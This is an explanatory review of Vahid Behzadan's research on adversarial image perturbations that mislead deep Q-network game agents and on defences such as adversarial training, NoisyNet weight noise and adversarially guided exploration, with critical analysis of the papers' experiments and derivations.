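# Vahid Behzadan's work on making deep Q-network agents robust to adversarial attack

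## How a DQN agent learns and how altered images mislead it

Vahid Behzadan, an associate professor at the University of New Haven, works on the security of machine learning. Much of his early research concerned the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to play a game or control a machine by estimating how much reward each possible action will bring in the long run. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, January 2017) showed that small changes to the images a DQN agent sees can mislead it. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, December 2017), a preprint, tested a defence in which agents kept learning while an attacker altered some of their observations. *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, June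 2018), published by Springer in the proceedings of the computer safety conference SAFECOMP 2018, tried adding random noise to the network's weights. Behzadan wrote the next two papers with William Hsu of Kansas State University. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (Behzadan and Hsu, June 2019) returned to learning under attack, and *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, June 2019) proposed a way to measure how easily an attacker can make an agent fail.

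### What the network learns

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′. In Pong the state is the picture on the screen. The agent can move its paddle up or down or leave it still, and it gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy collects as much total reward as possible, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, the value in the January 2017 experiments, a point won 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now.

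The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. With the true Q-values in hand, playing well would be easy: take the action with the highest one. The agent has to learn them, and it can do so because the Q-values of neighbouring steps have to agree with each other. An action should be worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state it leads to:

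Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The right-hand side is the learning target. Suppose a paddle movement earns nothing right away, and the network puts the best action in the next state at 0.80. The target is then 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. If the network's current estimate for the movement is 0.50, training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between 0.50 and 0.792. Over many such updates, value spreads backwards from the moment of a win to the moves that led up to it.

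A game screen can show too many different pictures to list their Q-values in a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead. Naive versions of this approach were unstable. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind got it to work on Atari games in a 2015 paper in *Nature*, and their fixes affect what an attacker can do.

The network's own estimates appear on both sides of the equation, so every update also moves the target. To limit this, the agent computes the right-hand side with a second copy of the network, the target network, whose weights stay frozen except when the current ones are copied in at fixed intervals. Consecutive frames of a game also look nearly alike, so a network that learned from them in order would train on long runs of near-duplicates. The agent therefore stores each experience (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory and learns from random batches of it. To find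 good moves that it does not yet rate highly, it uses ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. In the January 2017 experiments, ε began at 1 (entirely random play) and shrank during training. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so the input is a stack of four consecutive greyscale frames.

The agent picks its action from the current image and uses the next one to compute its learning target. Someone who can alter the images can therefore change what the agent does now and, if it is still learning, the Q-values it ends up with. Altered images also go into the replay memory, so later training batches can reuse them.

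### How a tiny change flips a decision

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network give a wrong output. The attacker works within a perturbation limit λ, the most that any one input value may change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a cheap one-step way to compute such a change, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

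x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, θ the network's weights, and J the training cost, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the cost and how steeply the cost would rise. FGSM uses only the direction, so it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly λ in the direction that raises the cost. A game-playing agent isn't given a correct answer for each frame, so the attacker can use the action the network prefers on the clean image as y and push the network away from it.

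The changes do damage because there are so many of them. A DQN for Atari games usually takes frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so a stack of four holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 input values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Let λ be 0.004, the limit in the December 2017 preprint, which is about one grey level in 255. Let the output of interest be the gap between the Q-value of the best action and that of the runner-up, and assume that the average gradient of this gap has a size of 0.01 per input value. (That last number is made up for illustration.) FGSM makes all the small effects point the same way, so to first order the gap shrinks by

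0.004 × 0.01 × 28,224 ≈ 1.1

DQN training keeps each reward between −1 and +1, so this shift is larger than the reward for a win in Pong. It would change the agent's choice in any state where the best action's estimated value was ahead by less than that. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.004, and every gradient had a size of exactly 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.007, or 168 times smaller.

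Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they tried to remove the weakness by training a network that classifies handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Adding FGSM images to the training data reduced the error rate to 17.9%, whereas training on images with random noise left it at 86% to 90%. These results are relevant to both defences that Behzadan later studied, although he added noise to the network's weights rather than to the pixels.

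The calculation above treats the network's response as a straight line between the clean image and the altered one. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples the same way, but measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) count against that explanation. The response bent significantly more along FGSM directions than along random ones, and the clean and altered images did not lie on the same straight piece. The figure of 1.1 is therefore a rough estimate, and the true shift for a particular image could be well above or below it.

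*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents projected gradient descent (PGD) as a multi-step form of FGSM. PGD takes several small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and keeping each pixel within λ of its original value. It is the stronger attack because it can adjust to changes in the gradient that a single step would miss.

Both methods need the gradient, which is computed from the network's weights. In a whitebox attack, the attacker knows the target network's weights. In a blackbox attack, the attacker does not, and instead trains a replica on the same task, computes the perturbation on the replica and shows the perturbed image to the target. This often works because two networks that have learned the same task tend to respond to the same image features and so have similar gradients. The gradients need not match closely. In the example above,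 if the replica's gradient signs agreed with the target's at three out of four pixels, the perturbation would still have half its full effect, a shift of about 0.56, because the quarter of the pixels with the wrong sign would cancel out another quarter.

### The attack of January 2017

When Behzadan and Munir began, most research on adversarial perturbations was about classifiers, networks that label images. They reasoned that a DQN learns in much the same way as a classifier and should also be vulnerable to these perturbations. They tested this on their own version of Pong, with frames of 80 × 80 pixels and a modest computer opponent. The agent won 51% of the time after about 1.5 million training iterations and more than 80% of the time after two weeks of training.

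To find out whether altered images can change a fixed network's choices at test time, they copied the network at regular intervals during training, drew 100 observations from the replay memory and tried to make the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which concentrates on the most influential pixels, succeeded every time. FGSM with a fixed limit became slightly less effective as the agent learned, losing one percent of success for every 100,000 observations. More than 70% of the perturbations also worked on a second network. That network had a similar architecture and had learned from the same replay memory, which are nearly ideal conditions for transfer, so the 70% is weak evidence of how well an attacker with a poorer replica would do. These tests also counted changed choices, and a changed choice in one frame does not always lose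 the agent a point.

Other researchers soon found the same weakness. *The Faults in Our π*s*, a 2018 survey by Behzadan and Munir, describes experiments from early 2017 in which Sandy Huang and colleagues misled agents trained with DQN and two other algorithms, TRPO and A3C. The DQN agents were the easiest to mislead.

The more novel part of the January paper is an attack on learning itself, which Behzadan and Munir called policy induction. The attacker starts with a policy it wants the agent to adopt. While the agent trains, the attacker alters the incoming images so that the action this policy would take has the highest Q-value in each new state. That Q-value feeds into the learning target, so the network gradually learns to rate the attacker's actions highest. The attacker does not know the agent's weights, so it computes the image changes on a replica that learns alongside the agent from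 the same observations.

In the experiment, the attacker tried to make the agent lose at Pong. The attacked agent's reward quickly fell below that of an undisturbed agent and stayed on a losing trend to the end. The paper plots the two reward curves but gives no final scores. Behzadan and Munir later wrote that the attack pushed the agent towards an "always-losing policy" in almost as many training steps as it takes to learn to play well.

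It seems clear from this that the attack ruins learning. It is less clear whether the attack can teach the agent any policy the attacker chooses, because an agent would also lose if the altered images had merely stopped it from learning anything useful. A more specific goal, such as always keeping the paddle at the top of the screen, would have tested this better.

Behzadan and Munir were pessimistic about defences in the paper. They argued that training on altered images cannot cover every possible perturbation and that the retrained network will have new weak spots. They had more hope for exploration. Their attack relies on the agent taking fewer random actions as training proceeds, so an agent that raised ε again whenever its performance dropped might escape it. Eleven months later, however, they tested training on altered images and reported that it helped.

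### The attacker in the later papers

The defence papers of December 2017 and June 2018 assume much the same attacker. It sits between the agent and the environment and can change each picture before the agent sees it, for instance by acting faster than the agent samples its surroundings or by delaying the picture. It can change any pixel, up to a limit of 0.004 in the first paper and 1/255, practically the same number, in the second. It cannot change the score, the weights, the exploration settings or the learning rule.

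This attack alters the images an agent sees but not its score, so the agent still receives true rewards, which it could use to learn to resist the attack. Behzadan and Munir list attacks that would deprive it of this reliable information, such as tampering with the reward signal or the replay memory, but neither defence paper tests against them.

The attacker's knowledge differs between experiments. For the December 2017 preprint, Behzadan and Munir assumed a worst case, a whitebox attacker with access to the network's weights throughout training. They also added a probability, P(attack), that the attacker alters any given observation, because a real attacker would be unlikely to alter every frame. That idea came from Jernej Kos and Dawn Song, who had studied intermittent attacks earlier in 2017. In the June 2018 paper, Behzadan and Munir used both whitebox and blackbox attacks on trained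 agents, but only blackbox attacks on agents still learning.

In Behzadan's 2019 papers with Hsu, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Instead of images, it observes four numbers, the position and speed of the cart and of the pole. In their formal analysis and their benchmark, Behzadan and Hsu assume that the attacker always succeeds in changing the agent's action. This lets them study how much damage a wrong action does separately from how hard it is to cause one.

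### Resilience and robustness

In December 2017, Behzadan and Munir named two ways an agent can withstand such an attacker. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well under attack, and resilience is the ability to recover from an attack. For example, an agent that normally wins at Pong by 20 points is fairly robust but not resilient if its lead drops to 15 when the attack starts and never returns to 20. If it instead starts losing every game, then learns to win by 20 again while the attack continues, it is resilient, though for a long stretch it was not robust at all.

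The later papers use these words differently. In June 2018 Behzadan and Munir wrote of the "resilience" of agents that had finished training, which no longer learn and so cannot recover in the 2017 sense. A year later Behzadan and Hsu defined both words as measurements of such agents. Resilience became the smallest number of altered observations needed to do the greatest possible damage, and robustness became the greatest damage an attacker can do with a fixed number of altered observations.

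## Learning while some observations are attacked

In the December 2017 experiments, Behzadan and Munir trained DQN agents on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Each agent learned undisturbed until its score was at or near its best, then continued learning under attack. The whitebox attacker used FGSM with the limit of 0.004 to make the agent choose a wrong action, without targeting a particular one. P(attack) was 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.0, depending on the run.

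The defence is just this continued learning, usually called adversarial training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes the method as putting adversarial frames into the replay memory. The agent keeps the same learning rule and receives no labels showing which frames are false.

The intermittent attacks that inspired this design came from Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017). They targeted a trained Pong agent either on every tenth frame or only when the agent's value estimate indicated that it was close to scoring. The first method altered 125 frames per episode and did little harm, while the second altered 120 and was very effective. Picking frames at random, as in the December 2017 experiments, is therefore inefficient, and an agent that copes with random attacks on 40% of frames might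 not cope with well-timed attacks on far fewer.

### What happened to the agents

At P(attack) = 0.2 and 0.4, scores in both games fell steadily, then recovered while the attack continued. At 0.8 and 1.0, they did not recover before the runs ended. This pattern held for agents with ε-greedy exploration and for agents with NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights, though they differed in how far their scores fell and how soon they began to recover.

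Part of the steady fall may come from Behzadan and Munir plotting the score as an average over the latest 100 episodes. Even if an agent's play collapsed suddenly, the plotted score would decline gradually, because good episodes from before the attack would stay in the average for a while. Kos and Song counted 125 attacks when they attacked one frame in ten, which implies Pong episodes of about 1,250 frames. If the DQN agents' episodes were about as long, the average would fall gradually over about 125,000 steps after a sudden collapse.

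An agent attacked on every frame plays a harder game than one attacked on every fifth frame, so a low training score could mean that the agent learned badly or only that the game was hard. To separate the two, Behzadan and Munir had the trained agents play without any attack. The agents from the 0.2 and 0.4 runs played almost as well as the original agent. Those from the 0.8 and 1.0 runs played much worse, so heavy attack had damaged what they learned as well as their play during training.

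In the last test, the attacker altered every frame, with the same method and limit as in training. Agents that had trained under attack scored higher than agents that had not. Behzadan and Munir give these results only as curves, but *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a gain in Pong from −21 to −5, where +21 is the best possible score. A score of −21 means losing without winning a point. At −5 the agent still loses, by something like 21 points to 16, so training under attack brought a real improvement but fell well short of a working defence.

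The improvement is also against the same attack the agents had trained on. Behzadan and Hsu later described the benefit of adversarial training as better resistance to perturbations made with the same technique. Kos and Song had found somewhat broader protection. Their agents, retrained on FGSM frames with limits of 0.001 and 0.005, also withstood FGSM changes much larger or smaller than those in training. They warned, however, that slower and more thorough attacks might still succeed.

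Kos and Song also retrained agents on frames with random noise, which gave some protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues, however, had found that noise hardly helped with handwritten digits. The size of the noise may explain the difference, since Kos and Song used noise of up to 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel, at least ten times their FGSM limits. Behzadan and Munir did not test agents trained on random noise, so their results do not show how much of the gain depended on the changes being adversarial.

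### Why an agent might recover

An altered picture affects the agent's learning in two ways. The first is through the learning target, which was 0.792 for the paddle movement in the earlier example. Suppose the attacker alters the next picture and the network's highest estimate for it drops from 0.80 to 0.50. The target falls to 0.495, and training on it teaches the agent to undervalue a movement that is as good as before.

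The same altered picture is also the starting point of the next experience. The agent stores it with the action it took and the actual reward, so it can learn the value of the position behind the altered picture. As those estimates improve, the false targets should become more accurate. On this reading, attacked experiences harm learning at first but later help correct the errors they caused.

Behzadan and Munir offered a simpler explanation of the turning point, which they called an intuitive interpretation. The replay memory holds only clean experiences when the attack starts, and altered ones must build up to a "critical mass" before they appear in training batches often enough for the agent to adapt.

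How quickly experiences from attacked steps build up in the replay memory depends on the memory's size. Behzadan and Munir do not state theirs, but Behzadan's 2019 experiments with Hsu used 50,000 entries. At P(attack) = 0.4, the agent replaces half of such a memory in 25,000 steps, and 40% of the new entries come from attacked steps, which is 20% of the whole memory. After 50,000 steps the agent has replaced every old entry, and the share stays at 40%. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used batches of 32 experiences. In a batch of that size, about 6 would come from attacked steps after 25,000 steps and about 13 after 50,000. The replay memory in that paper held a million frames, and at that size reaching 20% would take 500,000 steps.

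These shares count each experience once, by the observation the agent acted on. An experience also contains the observation that came next, and the attacker may have altered either. If the attacks are independent of each other, the chance that both are clean is (1 − P(attack))². This gives the following shares once the memory has turned over completely:

| P(attack) | Experiences with at least one altered observation | Fully clean experiences | Did the agents recover? |
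|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 64% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 64% | 36% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 96% | 4% | Not within the run |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | Not within the run |

So the agents recovered at 0.4 even though the attacker had touched nearly two thirds of their experiences.

A 2019 experiment gives some direct evidence that the contents of the memory matter. Behzadan and Hsu repeated the earlier experiment on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. At P(attack) = 0.8 and 1.0, the agent's score peaked early in the attack and then collapsed. They attributed the peak to clean experiences still in the memory. The effect disappeared about 50,000 steps after the attack began, just when the last of those experiences would have left the memory.

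A critical mass of altered experiences can't fully explain the recovery, though. At P(attack) = 0.8, altered experiences reach 20% of a 50,000-entry memory after 12,500 steps, twice as fast as at 0.4. If a critical mass were enough, the heavily attacked agents should have recovered first. They did not recover at all, so the agent seems to need something else. One candidate is a supply of clean experiences to keep its estimates accurate. Another is time, because the attacker recomputes its changes from the current weights, while the memory holds perturbations designed for older versions of the network.

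### Is the limit one half?

Behzadan and Hsu tried to derive how much attack an agent can tolerate. Assuming an attacker who always succeeds, they divide the replay memory into clean and attacked experiences. The attacked ones bias the agent's expected error, which is the average gap between the learning target and the current estimate. For the effect of this bias to shrink over time, they argue, the agent must draw clean experiences more and more often. If cᵢ(s) is the probability that a draw at training iteration i gives a clean experience starting in state s, the condition is

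cᵢ₊₁(s) > cᵢ(s)

They then say that, for an attacker who is content with any wrong action and an agent that samples its memory uniformly, this reduces to

cᵢ₊₁(s) > P(attack) for every state s

which they interpret as P(attack) < 0.5.

Neither step is easy to follow. The first condition requires a probability to rise, while the second requires it to exceed a fixed number, which is different. The first condition also fails at every attack rate. Clean experiences make up the whole memory when the attack starts, and at P(attack) = 0.2 their share falls to 80% and then levels off, without ever rising. The probability for a particular state could still rise if the agent visited that state more often, but it cannot rise for all states while the total is falling.

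Read literally, the second condition is far too strict. The probabilities cᵢ₊₁(s) for all states add up to at most 1, so with a thousand states at least one of them is 0.001 or less, and P(attack) would have to be lower still. The threshold of 0.5 follows only if one replaces the probability for each state with the overall share of clean experiences, 1 − P(attack), which exceeds P(attack) when P(attack) is below 0.5. The condition then becomes a sensible rule of thumb that the agent should see more clean observations than altered ones, but the derivation does not show that recovery depends on it.

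The rule also depends on what counts as a clean experience. If both observations in an experience must be unaltered, clean experiences are in the majority only when (1 − P(attack))² is above 0.5, which means P(attack) must be below about 0.29. The agents that recovered at 0.4 were above that limit.

The assumption of uniform sampling is also weak, because the settings that Behzadan and Hsu list for their CartPole agents include prioritised replay. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) introduced this method in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. The agent replays an experience more often if it last produced a large error, and every new experience enters the memory with the highest priority. Attacked experiences are likely to produce large errors, at least at first. Suppose their errors are three times as large as those of clean experiences, and the agent samples in proportion to the error raised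 to the power 0.6, one of the settings that Schaul and colleagues used on Atari games. At P(attack) = 0.4, attacked experiences would then make up about 56% of the draws, and they would reach half at a P(attack) of about 0.34. The method partly compensates by making smaller updates from frequently drawn experiences, so the real effect could be weaker, but the agent still doesn't learn from attacked observations in the proportion in which they occur.

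The experiments do not settle whether the limit is 0.5. On CartPole, Behzadan and Hsu used the same four attack rates as in 2017 and got the same split, with fairly quick recovery at 0.2 and 0.4 and none at 0.8 and 1.0 in the time they observed. They regard the 2017 results as consistent with a limit of 0.5, but those results are equally consistent with 0.45 or 0.75. Runs at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would have been an easy way to narrow the range. Zhang and colleagues later trained agents with half the frames under attack, which is the proposed limit, and found that the Pong agent could still win games without attacks, though by a smaller margin than an ordinary agent.

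The limit probably also depends on the learning algorithm. When Kos and Song retrained their Pong agents, they altered every frame, and the agents still returned to good performance. These agents used A3C, an algorithm that learns from several copies of the game running in parallel and keeps no replay memory. Their recovery shows that an agent can recover under constant attack, though it does not rule out a limit for DQN. DQN may be especially fragile. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that adversarial training in deep Q-learning can degrade an agent until it fails to learn the game.

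A deeper problem is that the analysis treats attacked experiences only as contamination. If that were right, the best P(attack) for training would be zero. But agents are trained under attack because they learn something from the altered pictures, so an analysis of how much attack is too much would have to weigh that benefit against the bias. Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge that real adversarial examples differ from the always-successful attacks in their theory, and that training on them works as a form of data augmentation, but they do not account for either point when calculating the limit.

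### Adversarially guided exploration

The second half of the 2019 paper proposes adversarially guided exploration (AGE), which was meant to achieve the same robustness as ordinary adversarial training with fewer altered observations. In ordinary adversarial training, every state has the same chance of being attacked. Behzadan and Hsu considered this wasteful because a mistake matters much more in some states than in others. One wrong push is easy to correct when the pole is upright and still, but it ends the episode when the pole is about to fall.

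AGE changes how the agent explores. An ε-greedy agent gives every action the same chance when it explores. An AGE agent explores just as often, with probability ε, but it favours the actions with the lowest Q-values, the ones an attacker would most like it to take. The probability of choosing action a when exploring is

ζ(s, a) = exp[(max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)) / ε] / Σ exp[(max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, α)) / ε]

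where the sum runs over all available actions α. The exploration rate ε appears a second time here, as a "temperature" that controls how strongly the agent prefers bad actions.

In a state with two actions worth 10 and 9, at ε = 1 the better action has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the worse one exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so the agent picks the worse action with probability 2.72/3.72 ≈ 0.73. At ε = 0.5 the weight of the worse action is exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and its probability is 0.88. The agent explores half the time at this ε, so overall it takes the worse action on 44% of steps, compared with 25% under ε-greedy exploration.

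In the paper's Algorithm 1, the agent computes ζ for every action and draws a random number. If the number is at most ε, it samples an action according to ζ. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. No step alters an observation, so with AGE in this form the agent learns what happens after a bad action and how to recover. It doesn't learn to handle altered observations, which is the purpose of adversarial training. The chance of exploring is also the same in every state, so AGE changes which actions the agent tries in the critical states that motivated it, but not how often it explores there.

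AGE has a further problem when the agent has more than two actions. Behzadan and Hsu wanted it to keep the standard guarantee that the agent continues to try every action as its play becomes greedy. But as ε shrinks, AGE puts nearly all its exploration into the action with the lowest Q-value. With Q-values of 10, 9 and 8 and ε = 0.1, the agent would try the middle action about once in 22,000 exploratory steps. If that action's estimate were too low, the agent might never find out. CartPole has only two actions, so the experiments could not reveal this problem.

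To test the method, Behzadan and Hsu trained a second DQN agent as an adversary that learned when to interfere with the CartPole agent. The adversary received a penalty of 1 for every observation it altered. It settled on a strategy after about 90,000 steps against an agent trained with ε-greedy exploration, but had not settled on one within 100,000 steps against the AGE agent. They also report that the adversary did less damage to the AGE agent and needed to alter more observations to do it. They concluded that AGE makes an agent more resilient.

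The evidence for this is thin. The plot for the ε-greedy agent continues to about 160,000 steps, but the one for the AGE agent stops at 100,000, so it would not show an adversary that settled at 105,000 steps. Both agents also performed very badly. An agent can earn at most 500 in an episode, and the scale for the reward lost by the AGE agent runs from 450 to 490, so even with AGE the adversary could take away around nine tenths of the reward.

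In the abstract, Behzadan and Hsu say they compare AGE with two other exploration methods, ε-greedy and parameter-space noise. The paper shows the adversary's progress against the ε-greedy agent but has no results for an agent labelled as using parameter-space noise. However, the table of settings lists parameter-space noise as the exploration method for the CartPole agents, so it is not certain which method the comparison agent used. Behzadan and Hsu also say that AGE needs significantly fewer samples than adversarial training, but they base this on comparing an AGE agent learning the task from the beginning with a trained agent recovering from an attack. A fair test would have given both methods the same starting point and the same attacker, and counted how many altered observations each needed to reach the same robustness.

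## Adding noise to the network's weights

Behzadan and Munir proposed NoisyNet as a defence in June 2018. Fortunato, Azar and colleagues at DeepMind had designed it to help agents explore, as described in *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017). Across 57 Atari games, NoisyNet raised the median score of DQN agents from 83 to 123, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

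### How NoisyNet works

An ordinary network stores one number for each weight. A NoisyNet stores two, a mean μ and a noise scale σ, and computes the weight w from them:

w = μ + σ · z

Here z is a random number that averages zero. Training adjusts μ and σ, while z is drawn afresh each time.

If a weight has μ = 0.03 and σ = 0.025, a draw of z = 0.8 makes it 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. If the next draw is −1.6, the weight becomes 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01, so it changes sign. These values are realistic for an untrained network. In a layer with 400 inputs, Fortunato and colleagues start every σ at 0.025 and every μ at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so at first the noise is about as large as the weights.

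Only the fully connected layers, which turn the image features extracted by the convolutional layers into Q-values, have noisy weights. To save computing time, the DQN version draws one random number for each input of a noisy layer and one for each output. It gets z for each connection by multiplying transformed versions of the numbers for that connection's input and output. A layer with 400 inputs and 100 outputs needs 500 random numbers this way, instead of about 40,000.

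A NoisyNet agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value under its current weights, instead of using ε-greedy exploration. It redraws the noise after every learning step, which in this DQN means before every action. The agent explores because the noise sometimes changes which action has the highest Q-value. This will happen often if two actions are worth 0.80 and 0.79, but rarely if they are worth 0.80 and 0.20. An ε-greedy agent explores equally often in both cases.

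Fortunato and colleagues tracked the noise in five games and found that it did not always fade as the agent learned. One might expect training to shrink σ, because once μ is the best value for a weight, any noise increases the error. The average σ in the last layer did fall in every game, but in the layer before it the average fell in only two games, one of them Pong, and rose in the other three. A defence that relies on randomness may therefore have more of it in some games than in others.

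Much of the interpretation below also depends on whether the noise stays on after training. Setting z to zero turns the agent into an ordinary fixed network. Behzadan and Munir do not state in the 2018 paper whether they did this for their test-time attacks. The instructions for *rl-attack*, their published code, include commands for attacking a trained NoisyNet agent but do not specify whether the agent still draws noise.

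### Why noise might protect an agent

Behzadan and Munir expected the noise to protect the agent because better exploration leads to a policy that generalises better, and such a policy should be harder to disturb with altered images. They also expected the random weights to make perturbations computed on a replica transfer less well.

The first reason is rather loose, because an agent needs wider gaps between its Q-values or smaller gradients to resist FGSM, and it can play very well without either. Behzadan and Munir measured neither the gaps nor the gradients. It is uncertain whether NoisyNet's higher scores come from exploration, since Fortunato and colleagues warned that the noise may also help by changing how training optimises the network's weights.

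The second reason is that a modest drop in agreement between the replica's gradient signs and the target's weakens an attack a lot. If agreement fell from 75%, as in the earlier example, to 60%, the attack would drop from half its full effect to a fifth.

But noise in the target's weights does not obviously cause such a loss. The attacker computes the perturbation on the replica, without using the target's current draw. Some draws make the target more sensitive to that perturbation and others less. Because z averages zero, the average shift in the Q-values should be about the same as with the noise off. If NoisyNet agents do resist transferred attacks, a more likely cause is that training with noise led them to different values of μ.

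*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) found that an image classification system was harder to attack through a replica when it picked a network at random from a pool for each query. The parallel with NoisyNet is partial, because the networks in a pool can differ from each other much more than two draws of a NoisyNet, which have the same convolutional layers and means.

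### The experiment of June 2018

Behzadan and Munir used three Atari games: Enduro, Assault and one printed as "Blackout". The last is apparently Breakout, the game used in their code examples. For each game they trained two ordinary DQN agents with ε-greedy exploration and two NoisyNet agents. The attacker used FGSM with a limit of 1/255.

After 200 million training iterations, Behzadan and Munir attacked the agents with whitebox and blackbox methods. The NoisyNet agents lost less performance than the ordinary ones in all three games, and Behzadan and Munir described the improvement under blackbox attack as significant. They then ran the blackbox policy induction attack of January 2017 on agents that were still learning. The ordinary agents got steadily worse in every game. The NoisyNet agents worsened much less, and in Assault the attack barely affected them.

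The paper has no table of scores, and its text has no mention of error bars or repeated runs. If one agent of each kind served as the replica, each comparison may be between a single NoisyNet agent and a single ordinary one. That is a small sample, because NoisyNet's noise levels can differ between training runs of the same game, as Fortunato and colleagues found with three runs per game. If the type of agent made no difference, NoisyNet would still come out ahead in all three games one time in eight.

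The training-time result also has an explanation unrelated, or nearly so, to transfer. The attack began when the agents were close to their best play, and by then an ε-greedy agent takes few random actions. NoisyNet learns its noise scales, so they could grow again when the attack increases the agent's errors. This resembles the remedy Behzadan and Munir suggested in January 2017, an agent that explores more whenever its performance drops. Running the same attack on ε-greedy agents with a higher ε would have shown whether extra exploration was enough.

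### The opposite result six months earlier

The December 2017 preprint also compared the two kinds of agent, and the ε-greedy agents mostly performed better. At P(attack) = 0.2 and 0.4, where agents recovered during training, the ε-greedy agents' lowest average score was higher than the NoisyNet agents', though the NoisyNet agents began to recover in fewer iterations. When the attacker then altered every frame at test time, the ε-greedy agents did better "in all cases".

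Behzadan and Munir concluded that ε-greedy agents were more robust and that NoisyNet agents might be more resilient. They hypothesized that the ε-greedy agents did better at test time because they took longer to reach their turning point and so learned from a wider variety of altered images, but they said this needed checking.

This explanation does not fit their results very well. The agents trained at P(attack) = 0.8 and 1.0 never reached a turning point, yet the advantage of ε-greedy was supposed to hold for them too. And if both kinds of agent trained for the same number of steps, they saw about the same number of altered images regardless of when they began to recover.

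In the 2018 paper, Behzadan and Munir cite the preprint as one of a few works on countermeasures, but they do not discuss the conflict. The two sets of experiments compare as follows:

| | December 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Breakout and Pong | Enduro, Assault and "Blackout" |
| Attack during training | Whitebox, any wrong action, 20% to 100% of frames | Blackbox, towards a policy the attacker chose |
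| Attack at test time | Whitebox | Whitebox and blackbox |
| Earlier training under attack | Yes | None mentioned |
| Perturbation limit | 0.004 | 1/255 (about 0.0039) |
| Smaller losses during training | ε-greedy | NoisyNet |
| Better under test-time attack | ε-greedy | NoisyNet |

The perturbation limit can't explain the difference, and the software probably can't either, because both papers used the same code libraries and basic network. The training-time results are easier to reconcile. NoisyNet could hinder the blackbox attacker of 2018 by disrupting transfer, which the whitebox attacker of 2017 didn't rely on.

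That leaves the whitebox attacks at test time, which both papers include. The main known difference here is that the 2017 agents had already trained under attack. Perhaps NoisyNet agents start out harder to mislead but gain less from such training. The choice of games may also matter, because Pong is one of the two games in which noise faded from both layers, so a NoisyNet agent there may have had little randomness left. But if "Blackout" is Breakout, the papers share one game, and the choice of games can't be the whole explanation. With so few agents, the difference in results could also plausibly be due to chance.

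A fairly small experiment would distinguish between these possibilities: train several agents of each kind on Breakout, half of them under attack, and then run the same whitebox and blackbox attacks on all of them. Neither paper includes this experiment, and Behzadan's 2019 work with Hsu did not resolve the conflict.

### Testing a random defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how a randomised defence can look stronger than it is. An attacker who computes the gradient from one random draw gets a poor estimate of the typical gradient, and the network may use a different draw when it sees the altered image. The attack then fails because the estimate was bad, but a better one may be easy to get.

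An attacker can counter the noise by averaging the gradient over many draws. As a made-up example, suppose the gradient at each pixel averages 0.01, but single draws are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.03. An attacker with one draw gets the sign wrong at about 37% of pixels and keeps only 26% of the attack's full average effect. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.003 and the share of wrong signs to about 0.04%, which restores nearly the whole effect.

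The problem was common at the time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradients that were random or otherwise hard to use. Their improved attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

Behzadan and Munir do not say whether the noise was on at test time, so it is unclear whether the objection applies to NoisyNet there. With the noise off, the agent is a fixed network and a whitebox attacker gets its exact gradient. With the noise on, an attacker who used a different draw from the agent's would have been weaker than necessary, and the paper does not mention averaging gradients over several draws. The blackbox results have a similar weakness, because the code allows replicas with or without noise and the paper does not say which kind was used. A noisy replica would give the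 attacker poor gradients even if the target were an ordinary network.

The objection cannot explain the December 2017 result, though, because poor gradients would have made the NoisyNet agents look stronger, and they did worse in that experiment.

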